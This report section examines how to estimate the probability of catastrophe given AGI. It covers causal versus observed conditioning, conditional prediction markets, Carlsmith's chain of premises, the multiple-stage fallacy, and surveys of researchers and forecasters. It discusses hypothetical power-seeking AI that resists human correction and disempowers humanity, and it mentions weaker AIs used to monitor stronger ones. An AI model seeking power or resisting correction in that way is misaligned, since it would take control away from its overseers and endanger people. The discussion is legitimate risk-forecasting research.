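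If AGI arrives late, progress after it is also likely to be slower, because difficult and expensive improvements would both delay AGI and slow what follows. Late arrival is therefore evidence of a more gradual transition, even if the extra years themselves do nothing to slow it. A gradual transition matters because many plans for controlling a powerful AI use weaker, trusted AIs to monitor it, and these may not be able to keep up if capabilities jump.

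Forethought thinks the most convincing counterargument is that current methods might be unusually safe. Developers first train today's models on human writing, which teaches the models a great deal about human values. The later AGI arrives, the more likely developers are to build it with a different method. If they trained it from scratch to win at something like a strategy game, giving it human goals might be much harder.

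If a missing idea delays AGI while chips keep improving, whoever finds the idea will be able to run an enormous number of AGIs immediately. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) adds that better chips and algorithms might eventually let people train dangerous AI on a university department's equipment, which would make a treaty almost impossible to enforce. A treaty might also collapse, as arms control agreements have, before anyone had solved alignment, and AGI would then arrive late but in the same sort of race as before.

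The people who now worry most about AI could also lose influence. Many of them work at or with the leading companies, and Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* predicts that they will have less say if governments take over AI projects or China takes the lead. Forethought thinks China and the United States are about equally likely to be ahead by 2045.

Some reasons to fear delaying AGI have no bearing on P(doom|AGI). Alexander points out that nuclear war and engineered pandemics become a greater threat the longer the world waits for AI that could help prevent them, until the added danger outweighs the benefit of further alignment work. A disaster that wiped out humanity before AGI existed would not count toward P(doom|AGI), but a war that killed a billion people without ending AI research would be relevant, because AGI might then arrive in a poorer and more hostile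 world.

Forethought also estimated how good the future would be if AI did not take over. It judged a 2035 transition to be roughly 30–50% better than one in 2027 and 55–90% better than one in 2045. The 2045 date did badly mainly because authoritarian governments might have more influence by then. These figures are not estimates of takeover risk, and Forethought says it could easily have ranked the dates differently on another day. They do show that whether delay seems helpful depends on how doom is defined, since arrival in 2045 may appeal to someone who counts only AI takeover but not to someone who also counts permanent dictatorship.

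The timing of a delay may also matter. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom finds that the best course is often to reach AGI quickly and pause briefly before deploying it fully, though he warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. A pause at that stage doesn't change when AGI arrives, so an estimate based only on the arrival date would not account for it.

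### Observing AGI and bringing it about

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments intervene. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that the world is not on course to have that time.

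The danger from superintelligence could depend on why it arrives when it does. Someone who learned only that it would arrive in 2040 might infer that governments had cooperated, and so expect things to go fairly well. But if it arrived then because a war had destroyed the world's chip factories and delayed it by ten years, without any such cooperation, the danger could be much greater.

The same problem affects the arrival of AGI itself. Suppose the world is equally likely to be lax or strict about AI safety. AGI has a 90% chance of arriving in a lax world and 30% in a strict one. If it arrives, it has a 30% chance of ending in doom in a lax world and 10% in a strict one. In 1,000 futures:

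| | Lax | Strict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| AGI arrives | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| AGI arrives and doom follows | 135 | 15 | 150 |

P(doom|AGI) is 150 out of 600, or 25%. Before learning whether AGI will arrive, a forecaster thinks the world is 50% likely to be lax. After learning that it will, the forecaster raises this to 75%, because 450 of the 600 AGI futures are lax.

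Now suppose someone brings about AGI in all 1,000 futures, lax or strict. AGI's existence is then no evidence of whether the world is lax. Doom follows in 30% of the 500 lax futures and 10% of the 500 strict ones, or 200 of the 1,000 futures (20%). Statisticians write this probability as P(doom|do(AGI)), where "do" means that someone makes AGI happen rather than just learning that it exists. P(doom|AGI) and P(doom|do(AGI)) average the same two risks, but the first weights them by each kind of world's share of futures with AGI, and the second by its share of all futures.

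The 20% estimate is based on the assumption that AGI forced into existence in a strict world would be as safe as AGI that arrived there anyway. That may be too generous, because a person who got around strict rules might also ignore safety. AGI would have arrived anyway in 150 of the strict futures. If forcing it into the other 350 carried a 40% risk, 140 of those would end in doom, and the total number of doomed futures would rise from 200 to 305. The probability of doom would then be about 31% if someone brought AGI about, compared with 25% if a forecaster simply observed that AGI existed. To estimate the effect of an action, a forecaster therefore needs to specify how someone would carry it out.

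In Astral Codex Ten's list of opinions, Alexander gives a 15% chance that talks with China would produce a well-designed pause if the United States decided today that it wanted one. An American government would probably decide this only after some frightening AI disaster, which might also make China readier to agree. Alexander therefore imagines the change of policy "magically" happening without such a disaster.

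### What conditional markets measure

Economists have met this problem in conditional prediction markets, which work like de Finetti's called-off bets. Traders might bet on whether there will be a war if the United States moves its troops, and separately on whether there will be one if it does not. In *Conditional Markets*, a 2002 talk, the economist Robin Hanson suggested comparing the two prices to judge whether moving the troops is wise, but he listed "decision selection bias" as a potential problem: the circumstances that lead a government to move troops may themselves make war more likely.

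*Prediction market does not imply causation*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, gives a real example. In 2022 a prediction market that used internet points implied an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and a 5.4% chance if it did not. This gap could exist even if a no-fly zone were not itself dangerous, because declaring one might reveal that NATO's leaders were aggressive, and their other decisions would cause the war. The leaders' aggressiveness plays the same role as laxness in the AGI example.

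*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post, gives an example in which Kim Jong-Un's remaining in power makes both a Hillary Clinton presidency and a nuclear attack on the United States more likely. A market would then put the chance of an attack given a Clinton presidency at one in three, even though electing Clinton would have no effect on whether an attack occurs. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* explains that if P(A|B) is 90%, there is a 90% chance of A if you observe B, but you can't infer from this the chance of A if you *do* B.

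One remedy is to ask for separate forecasts in each kind of world. If traders put doom given AGI at 30% in a lax world and 10% in a strict one, we can calculate both the 25% and the 20% once we also know how likely each world is and how likely AGI is in each. Dynomight is wary of this method because the forecaster has to account for every common cause and must not include anything that is itself a consequence of the action. With AGI, there are many common causes, including the technical method, the number of competitors, relations between countries and how difficult alignment turns out to be.

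Using the market to make the decision can distort the estimate in another way. Suppose a government promises to allow AGI only if traders put the risk of doom below 10%, and a trader thinks the true risk is 20%. If other traders come to agree, the price will rise above 10%, the government will not allow AGI, and everyone will get their money back. The trader therefore has little to gain from being right and may not bother to bet. If enough pessimists stay away, the price will be too low. Dynomight describes the same effect in a market on whether a blogger will reinstate banned commenters, where the blogger reads only the appeals that traders think are promising.

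This is hard to fix because nobody can check a forecast about an action that nobody took, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that no scoring rule reliably rewards honest forecasters if the decision-maker always chooses the action with the best forecast. According to *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), in some of these markets a well-informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by steering it towards a worse option.

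The standard solution is to choose at random at least some of the time. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die and, if it lands on 20, flipping a coin to decide. This would be a reasonable way to run a medical trial, but no sensible government would decide whether to build AGI that way. Estimates of what would happen if someone built AGI will therefore have to come mostly from arguments about causes.

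### Forecasts that change the risk

Publishing a forecast can change the danger it describes, much as election predictions may affect how people vote. Commenters raised this when the Future Fund offered prizes for changing its estimates, such as its 15% probability of catastrophe given AGI by 2070. One argued that the fund and its prize both made AGI less dangerous, and that the answers would also affect the risk. A high estimate would reduce the danger by leading people to do more about it, while a low one would have the opposite effect.

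A simple model shows how a forecaster could allow for this. Suppose the risk would be 30% if nobody were worried, and every 10 percentage points in the published forecast prompt enough safety work to cut the risk by 5 points. If the forecast is *f*, the risk is 30% − *f*/2. Publishing 30% lowers the risk to 15%, and publishing 0% leaves it at 30%. Only a forecast of 20% matches the resulting risk, since 30% − 10% = 20%. A forecaster who published 30% may later look alarmist, even though the risk would have been 30% if nobody had listened.

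One commenter on the prize preferred to remove the feedback by assuming no significant further progress in alignment or AI governance. In the extreme case, this means asking what would happen if someone invented AGI tomorrow. The commenter thought this assumption would make it much easier to argue for a risk above 35%, or even above 75%. Another participant replied that a prediction made this way did not seem useful.

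It is a poor estimate of P(doom|AGI), because people will keep working on safety in most of the futures in which AGI arrives later. But it can serve as a baseline for measuring what that work achieves. Alexander gives a similar pair of figures for the first AIs that humans could no longer stop: a 50% chance that they would want to eliminate humanity if companies did only as much safety work as normal commercial incentives encourage, and a 20% chance given how much they do now. On those estimates, the additional work lowers the chance by 30 percentage points.

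The closer AGI is, the less it matters whether a forecaster assumes further progress, because there is less time for it. For someone who expects AGI next month, the estimate for AGI invented tomorrow is almost the same as P(doom|AGI), unless people can still make progress after AGI exists but before it can destroy humanity.

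## Estimates built from chains of conditional steps

Toby Ord's one in ten is the product of two numbers, one for arrival and one for what follows. Other forecasters split the second number into several steps and estimate each one on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. The chain rule of probability guarantees the right answer if every number in the chain is right:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

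If the first step in a chain is the arrival of AGI, multiplying the remaining conditional probabilities gives the probability of catastrophe given AGI. This is harder with real chains, because AGI's arrival can be spread over more than one step, and forecasters may forget to assume it has arrived when they estimate the later steps.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the chain that most people making later estimates borrow or criticise. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Power helps with almost any objective, so an APS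 system with a flawed objective might resist people who tried to correct it.

| By 2070 | Probability given the earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe APS systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
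| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith puts step 3 at 40%, even though he expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. Developers need only a system that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, and testing should expose many of the situations where it would behave badly. The trillion dollars in step 5 is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less harm than the permanent defeat of humanity.

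Carlsmith treated these numbers as rough. Using low and high values for the steps gave results from about 1% to 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood. Catastrophes that happen without one of the steps might add another percentage point or two.

### Finding the arrival step

Without step 1, the product rises from 5.1% to 7.9%. But step 1 is only the claim that people *could* build APS systems, so 7.9% is the risk given that such systems are feasible, which includes futures in which nobody builds one.

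If the condition is that APS systems exist, most of step 2 must also be removed from the calculation, because companies seldom build expensive things they have little reason to want. If we assume that people build APS systems exactly when the first two steps hold, the risk given that these systems exist is 40% × 65% × 40% × 95%, or 9.9%.

The existence of AGI is a third condition. Carlsmith's main doubt about step 2 is that collections of specialised programs might do the work without any system that plans strategically. Such a collection could count as AGI if it did the full range of human intellectual work, so the calculation should include futures where humanity survives this kind of AGI. Using Carlsmith's other numbers, P(doom|AGI) is about 8% if AGI arrives whenever APS systems become feasible, and nearer 10% if every AGI is an APS system. Both figures leave out catastrophes after 2070,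 and Carlsmith notes that a later date would raise the estimate.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% but left the old numbers for the individual steps in the report. Expecting AI to arrive sooner cannot explain the whole increase, because the other five steps would give only 7.9% even if step 1 were certain. Carlsmith must also have become more worried about a later step, or about routes to catastrophe outside the chain. In an exchange with Nate Soares about the report, Carlsmith had already considered raising the probability of step 5, because an AI that can do a trillion dollars of damage may well be able to go on to disempower humanity.

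However, some increase over time was to be expected. Carlsmith points out that people who think doom is unlikely should usually expect to become less worried, but that the reverse can be true for someone who sees a small risk if some likely event occurs. With the original numbers, there is a 65% chance that the estimate will rise from 5.1% to 7.9% as APS systems become feasible, and a 35% chance that it will fall to zero because they don't by 2070. A reader who now considers the first two steps settled, given how hard companies are competing to build AI agents, should start from about 10%, even if their views on alignment haven't changed.

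### Why Soares got 77%

The appendix to the report reduces the argument to three steps: APS systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than tempting but unsafe ones (35%), and the unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). Multiplying these gives 4.6%. Soares assigns the same steps 85%, 95% and 95%, which gives 77%. Of the remaining 23 percentage points, 15 come from futures in which APS systems are not feasible by 2070, and he was mostly hoping for that extra time.

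Differing estimates of whether AGI will arrive account for very little of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's 85% for arrival, his overall estimate of catastrophe would be 6%, and if Soares adopted Carlsmith's 65%, his would be 59%. Given that AGI is feasible, Carlsmith's estimate is 7% and Soares's is 90%.

One reason for the gap is that Soares and Carlsmith disagree about warnings. Soares thinks an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would be almost able to kill everyone, so humanity would be lucky to get a warning that it survived. He also expects people to waste any warning they get. He predicted that after COVID-19 governments would not even ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling but pointed to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island,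 much smaller disasters that provoked strong reactions against nuclear power. If an AI killed 50 million people before humans regained control, he would expect research bans and perhaps threats to bomb large computing clusters.

Carlsmith and Soares also disagree about how much practice researchers will get. Carlsmith expects them to spend years working with and learning from APS systems that are too weak to take over. Soares expects the decisive work to happen in a short period between the first sufficiently capable system and the first reckless use of one.

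Another reviewer of the report kept Carlsmith's 65% for feasibility and 95% for the last step but put 90%, 75%, 90% and 80% on the steps between. This gave 30% overall and 46% given feasibility, about six times Carlsmith's figures. This reviewer thought a chain of steps towards disaster encourages people to picture one AI system and ask whether it will go wrong. Lasting safety requires that *nobody* deploy a system that could disempower humanity, which is much more demanding when many companies and countries can build one.

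### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares also objected to the method. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making an event look improbable by dividing it into many steps. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* describes the standard example. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential nominee. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each stage, and so at most a 2% chance of the nomination. By late March Trump had passed four of the stages. A 50% chance at each of the remaining two would have given him a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75%, and he won the nomination.

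Three mistakes can contribute to such a result. According to the passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016), the first and most important is multiplying absolute probabilities instead of conditional ones. Silver was probably imagining the Trump of 2015 in the later stages, but a Trump who had survived the earlier stages would have to be a stronger candidate than Silver thought. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* adds that even people who know to use conditional probabilities find it hard to change their minds enough about something they are only imagining.

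The second mistake is to avoid very high probabilities because they feel overconfident, even when the earlier steps make the next one almost certain. The third is to leave out other routes to the same result. Carlsmith concedes, for example, that people might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in step 2.

A small model shows how much the first mistake can matter. In it, the world is equally likely to be careless or careful with AGI, and a catastrophe requires three separate failures. Each failure has a 90% chance in a careless world and a 10% chance in a careful one. On its own, each has a 50% chance, so a forecaster who forgets to update will multiply the three 50% chances together and get 12.5%. The correct answer is the average of 72.9% and 0.1%, which is 36.5%. One failure is a sign that the world is careless, so after the first failure the chance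 of the second rises to 82%, and after two failures the chance of the third is 89%.

Soares suspected that Carlsmith's 5% came largely from this kind of error. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain at every step will drift towards 50% each time, which gives 12.5% over three steps and 1.6% over six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares then tested himself on the six-step version. His estimates of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100% multiply to 69%, lower than the 77% he had reached with three steps.

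Carlsmith's own estimate was slightly lower with three steps (4.6%) than with six (5.1%). This is weak evidence against Soares's suspicion, because Carlsmith was trying to keep the versions consistent. The appendix also restates the argument as a list of ways for things to go well. Soares replied that this changes nothing, because catastrophe still requires every step to go wrong.

Carlsmith argued in defence that some predictions do need many things to happen. A forecast that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them deserves a very low probability, and merging the steps would hide the reason. Carlsmith thought the argument for doom has to, at a minimum, separate the arrival of AI from the death or defeat of everyone.

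Kaufman also defends the method, which he used to estimate the probability that cryonics would work. Yudkowsky had criticised that estimate alongside Silver's. Kaufman argues that listing the steps makes forecasters think about each one and helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to plan too optimistically. Yudkowsky's two examples of failure are too few to show that the method usually makes forecasts worse.

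Removing the step for AGI's arrival from a chain eliminates one source of error, but it doesn't correct later estimates that a forecaster made while picturing today's AI.

### The same mistake in reverse

Soares puts the probability of doom within our lifetimes above 90%. He considers doom the default and thinks survival, which others treat as the default, requires a long run of successes. Researchers must solve the technical problem, the team that builds AGI must act sensibly, and the world must stop less careful teams from building their own. If each of these had an independent 50% chance, humanity's chance of survival would be only 12.5%.

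An obvious reply is that this argument applies the multiple-stage fallacy to survival. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* notes that people find moderate probabilities reasonable. A long list of requirements can therefore make an event look too unlikely, and a long list of ways it could happen can make it look too likely. Ten independent routes to disaster with a 10% chance each give a 65% total risk. If the true chance of each is 3%, the total is 26%, but few people can tell 3% from 10% by intuition.

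Soares accepts that the successes are correlated. A civilisation competent enough to solve one of the problems is more likely to solve the others, so the chance of survival is greater than the product of the separate probabilities. That chance cannot fall below the chance that he is wrong about how competently humanity will handle AGI, however many problems he lists. He thinks the chance that he is wrong is small, and his main evidence is again the pandemic, during which the US government banned private COVID tests.

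This answer deals with the arithmetic, but the conclusion depends on a judgement about competence, and Chernobyl and COVID support different judgements. It also leaves open how many failures a catastrophe requires. In the model of careless and careful worlds, the risk is 36.5% if all three failures must occur and 63.5% if any one is enough. Forecasters who ignored the correlation would estimate 12.5% and 87.5%, so accounting for it brings the two estimates much closer together but doesn't make them agree.

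Reality probably lies between the two structures, because some safeguards can replace others. Soares says that a good enough technical solution might make global coordination unnecessary. One critic noticed that his list also assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. This is the third mistake in reverse, because it leaves out a route to survival.

### How much the condition changes an estimate

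A specialist in modelling complex inferences tried to handle correlation directly in an essay for the Future Fund's prize. He or she replaced the chain with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each proposition can depend on several others and influence several more. In a simple example, there is a 30% chance that AGI is feasible and a 60% chance that people have an incentive to build it. If AGI is feasible, the probability that people build it is 90% if they have the incentive and 5% if they don't. The chance that AGI exists is then about 17%.

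The incentive also makes people more likely to deploy AGI once they have it. In the example, the probability of a strong incentive rises from 60% to 96% if we assume AGI exists, because almost nobody builds AGI without one. A chain that estimated deployment using the original 60% would underestimate the risk from AGI.

In the full network, the risk of extinction-level catastrophe from misaligned AGI was 1.68% by 2070 and 6.53% by 2100. Given AGI by 2070, the risk rose to 5.32% by 2070 and 11.22% by 2100. Dividing 1.68% by 5.32% gives the model's probability that AGI arrives by 2070, about 32%. The same division does not work for 2100, because only the 6.53% includes risk from AGI that first arrives after 2070. The conditional risk more than doubles between the two dates because AGI built by 2070 has another thirty years to cause a catastrophe.

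A 2025 review arguing against Yudkowsky and Soares's book ends up with a similarly low overall figure for a different reason. The reviewer lists five things that could prevent doom, much like the layers of protection in *AI Survival Stories*, and estimates each on the assumption that the others have failed:

- Nobody builds superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training is enough to prevent catastrophic misalignment (70%).
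- Researchers solve alignment some other way (70%).
- People shut AI down after a near miss (60%).
- AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone (20%).

The chance that all five fail is 90% × 30% × 30% × 40% × 80%, or 2.6%. Without the first factor, it is 2.9%. The condition makes little difference because the reviewer is already fairly sure that someone will build superintelligence.

| | Arrival by the date used | Doom overall | Doom given arrival |
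|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, six steps | 65% | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| Reviewer of Carlsmith's report | 65% | 30% | 46% |
| Soares, three steps | 85% | 77% | 90% |
| Bayesian network, by 2070 | 32% | 1.7% | 5.3% |
| 2025 book review, no date | 90% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

"Arrival" means feasibility in the first three rows, AGI in the fourth and superintelligent agents in the fifth. The book reviewer gives a higher overall risk than the Bayesian network but a lower risk given arrival.

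The review's 2.9% depends heavily on its second 70%, the chance of solving alignment some other way. If ordinary training produced an AI that wanted to disempower everyone, this would suggest that alignment was harder than the reviewer had thought. Lowering that 70% to 40% would double the conditional risk to 5.8%. The reviewer does not consider an estimate near 30% unreasonable, and gives a separate figure of about 8% for people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in the near future.

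### Bates's 1.6%

Bates, who also entered the Future Fund's prize, made another estimate of this kind. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argued that the best estimate of the probability of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI was about 1.6%, about a tenth of the fund's own 15%.

Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's chain that assumed the invention of AGI. The average answers were 97.2% for strong incentives, 72.8% for alignment being much harder than misalignment, 62.5% for nobody deliberately giving AGI a catastrophic task, 85.1% for AGI getting the chance to do great damage, 57.0% for this growing into the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and 87.2% for that being an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these averages gives 18.7%.

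When Bates asked for the overall risk directly, the average was 23.2%. Among the 14 self-described experts, the chain gave 29.6% and the direct question 39.1%. The multiple-stage fallacy would explain the chain's lower results, though respondents may also have been thinking of catastrophes that did not fit the steps.

Bates got from 18.7% to 1.6% using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the question of why we see no alien civilisations. A computer built 5,000 artificial forecasts, taking the answer to each step from a randomly chosen respondent. About half of these forecasts put the risk below 3%, while roughly one in twenty put it at 50% or more. Low answers have a strong effect because the answers are multiplied together, so later steps cannot raise the total. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% give 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves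 that total unchanged.

The simple average of the 5,000 forecasts is about 9.6%. Bates's 1.6% is their geometric mean of odds. To calculate this, one converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies all *n* odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back into a probability. For forecasts of 1% and 49%, the simple average is 25% and the geometric mean of odds is 9%.

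Critics replied that only the simple average gives the probability of catastrophe. If someone picks at random between a coin that lands heads 1% of the time and one that lands heads 49% of the time, the chance of heads is 25%, the simple average. By the same reasoning, Bates's own results imply a probability higher than 1.6%. The risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the artificial forecasts, and if each forecast is an equally likely description of the world, these alone contribute 2.7 percentage points to the average.

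The case for the geometric mean is stronger when the task is to combine several experts' opinions about the same event. Its supporters say it has beaten the simple average in large tests of real forecasts, and it treats 99.99% as a much stronger opinion than 99%. Bates weakly preferred it but cared more about the spread of the forecasts, which is lost in any single number. If a house has a 10% chance of catching fire, its owner might do better to find out whether a bad electrician wired it than to prepare for an average house. Investigating which kind of world we live in is worthwhile for the same reason, but the probability of a fire is still 10% until somebody checks the wiring.

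A separate objection concerns the random mixing of answers. Take one respondent who says 10% at all six steps and another who says 99% at all six. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, with an average of 47%. Mixing their answers at random gives an average of only 2.6%, because nearly every artificial forecast contains a few of the 10% answers. Yet the two respondents probably disagree about something basic that affects every step, so one of them is likely to be roughly right throughout. Bates found only modest correlations between most of the survey's answers, but when a commenter suggested keeping each person's answers together, the results did change:

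| | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed between people | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

For someone who thinks one of the respondents is right and gives them all equal weight, the appropriate figure is 17.3%, which is close to the Future Fund's 15%. Even this figure covers only AGI that escapes control. The chain ends whenever somebody deliberately gives an AGI a catastrophic task, so those futures count as survival in all four of the table's numbers.

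## What surveys, forecasters and prediction markets have reported

Bates's 42 respondents came from communities already interested in AI risk. Larger and more varied groups have also estimated the danger, sometimes assuming that human-level AI exists and sometimes not. If AI can cause catastrophe only through AGI, and both kinds of estimate cover the same period and outcomes, a consistent unconditional estimate cannot exceed the conditional one, because it equals the conditional one multiplied by the probability of AGI.

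The test also works for groups. If nobody's unconditional estimate is above their conditional one, the group's unconditional mean and median cannot be above the conditional ones either. Dividing the median unconditional estimate by the median chance of AGI to get a conditional estimate can mislead, however. Suppose three people put the chance of AGI at 20%, 50% and 100%, and the chance of catastrophe if it arrives at 50%, 4% and 10%. Their unconditional estimates are 10%, 2% and 10%. Dividing the median of these (10%) by the median chance of AGI (50%) gives 20%, which is twice the group's median conditional estimate of 10%.

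### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from the research group AI Impacts and its lead researcher, Katja Grace, whose counterarguments to the case for doom appear earlier in this report. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team wrote in 2023 to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for AI that can outperform humans at all tasks.

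Assuming that HLMI "will at some point exist", nearly every respondent divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They also answered one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". These three questions did not mention HLMI.

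| 2023 question | Assumes HLMI? | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | Yes | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI, at any time | No | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, because humans cannot control AI | No | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI within 100 years | No | 5% | 14.4% |

The 5% medians in the first two rows just pass the test, but the means fail it, since 16.2% is well above 9%. Many researchers also gave estimates above 9%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance on the conditional question. In the journal version of the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart put the share at 38% to 51%, depending on the question.

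One possible explanation is that respondents feared AI weaker than HLMI. HLMI is a demanding standard, and a less capable AGI might destroy humanity before anyone reached it. But respondents would have to consider this risk very large. If they gave HLMI an 80% chance of ever existing, it would contribute 80% × 9%, or 7.2 percentage points, to the overall risk. The other 9 points would have to come from the 20% of futures without HLMI, so AI would have to cause doom in 45% of those. If respondents were more than about 92% sure that HLMI would ever exist, even certain doom in all the other futures could not account for the rest of the overall risk.

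The wording of the questions is a likelier explanation. Someone who expects AI to rule kindly might count that as disempowerment but not as an extremely bad outcome. The conditional question also asks people to divide their probability among five outcomes, and those who spread it over several have less left for the last one. The third row of the table shows how much wording can matter even when HLMI isn't involved. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause doom, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined, yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. The survey therefore can't show how much of the researchers' concern depends on whether HLMI arrives.

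The conditional question counts disasters more than a hundred years away, which the hundred-year question leaves out. A lower answer to the hundred-year question would therefore not have shown that respondents doubted HLMI would arrive. People also tend to drop the qualifications when they repeat that question's 14.4% mean. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, calls it "extinction risk", although the question included disempowerment.

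Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey might lean towards alarm. AI Impacts replied that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that activists did not produce the 5%, but a weaker reason to trust the number, because some of these respondents could not remember ever thinking about the subject. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, and that the least concerned were the least familiar with them.

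The conditional median was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but had not published the results by the end of October 2025. In spring 2026, traders in Manifold's market *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* were still waiting for the results and gave a 69% chance that the next conditional median would be above 5%.

### Newer surveys

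Estimates can depend more on who is asked than on whether the question assumes AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters who resembled junior AI professionals, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. Three-quarters of them gave HLMI more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, while 38% of the researchers in the 2023 survey put the chance at 10% or more. Both groups assumed that HLMI exists, so different views on whether it will arrive cannot by themselves explain the gap.

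*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an even higher mean, 50.5%, among people who chose to attend a Harvard event on AI risk and answered before it began. Their question was close to the unconditional one that produced a mean of 16.2% in 2023, but it asked them to imagine AI development continuing "unimpeded". That wording excludes some futures in which a ban prevents AGI, which brings the question closer to a conditional one and may explain part of the increase. AI also advanced a great deal between the two surveys.

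Other recent surveys define catastrophe as something far milder than human extinction. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, 40% of national security professionals gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people (about one person in 800) by 2050. The median respondent was 90% confident that AGI would arrive by 2040, so conditioning on AGI would change little. Someone with that confidence who put the risk at 5% could put it at no more than 5.6% given AGI, even if AGI caused every such catastrophe. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of risk.

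*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey that asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, without asking for probabilities. Existential risk was much less prominent in their answers than the AI Impacts figures might suggest. The two findings are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

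### A tournament, an argument and a panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve predictions, has investigated why estimates differ so much. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other, with prizes for doing it well. They included specialists in particular risks and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting political and economic events. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period.

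| Median estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Individual estimates of the probability of extinction caused by AI varied far more. Among the nonzero estimates, the lowest 5% were below about one in a million and the highest 5% were above 37%.

These estimates do not assume AGI, so the superforecasters' figure may be lower because they doubted that AGI would arrive. For that to explain the whole gap between 2.13% and 12%, they would have had to put the chance of AGI by 2100 at about 18% if the experts considered it certain, and lower if the experts did not.

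FRI tested this more directly in spring 2023, when it brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk, most of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about it. For eight weeks they read, talked and looked for the sources of their disagreement. At the end, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. But both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance, and the concerned group gave it 88%.

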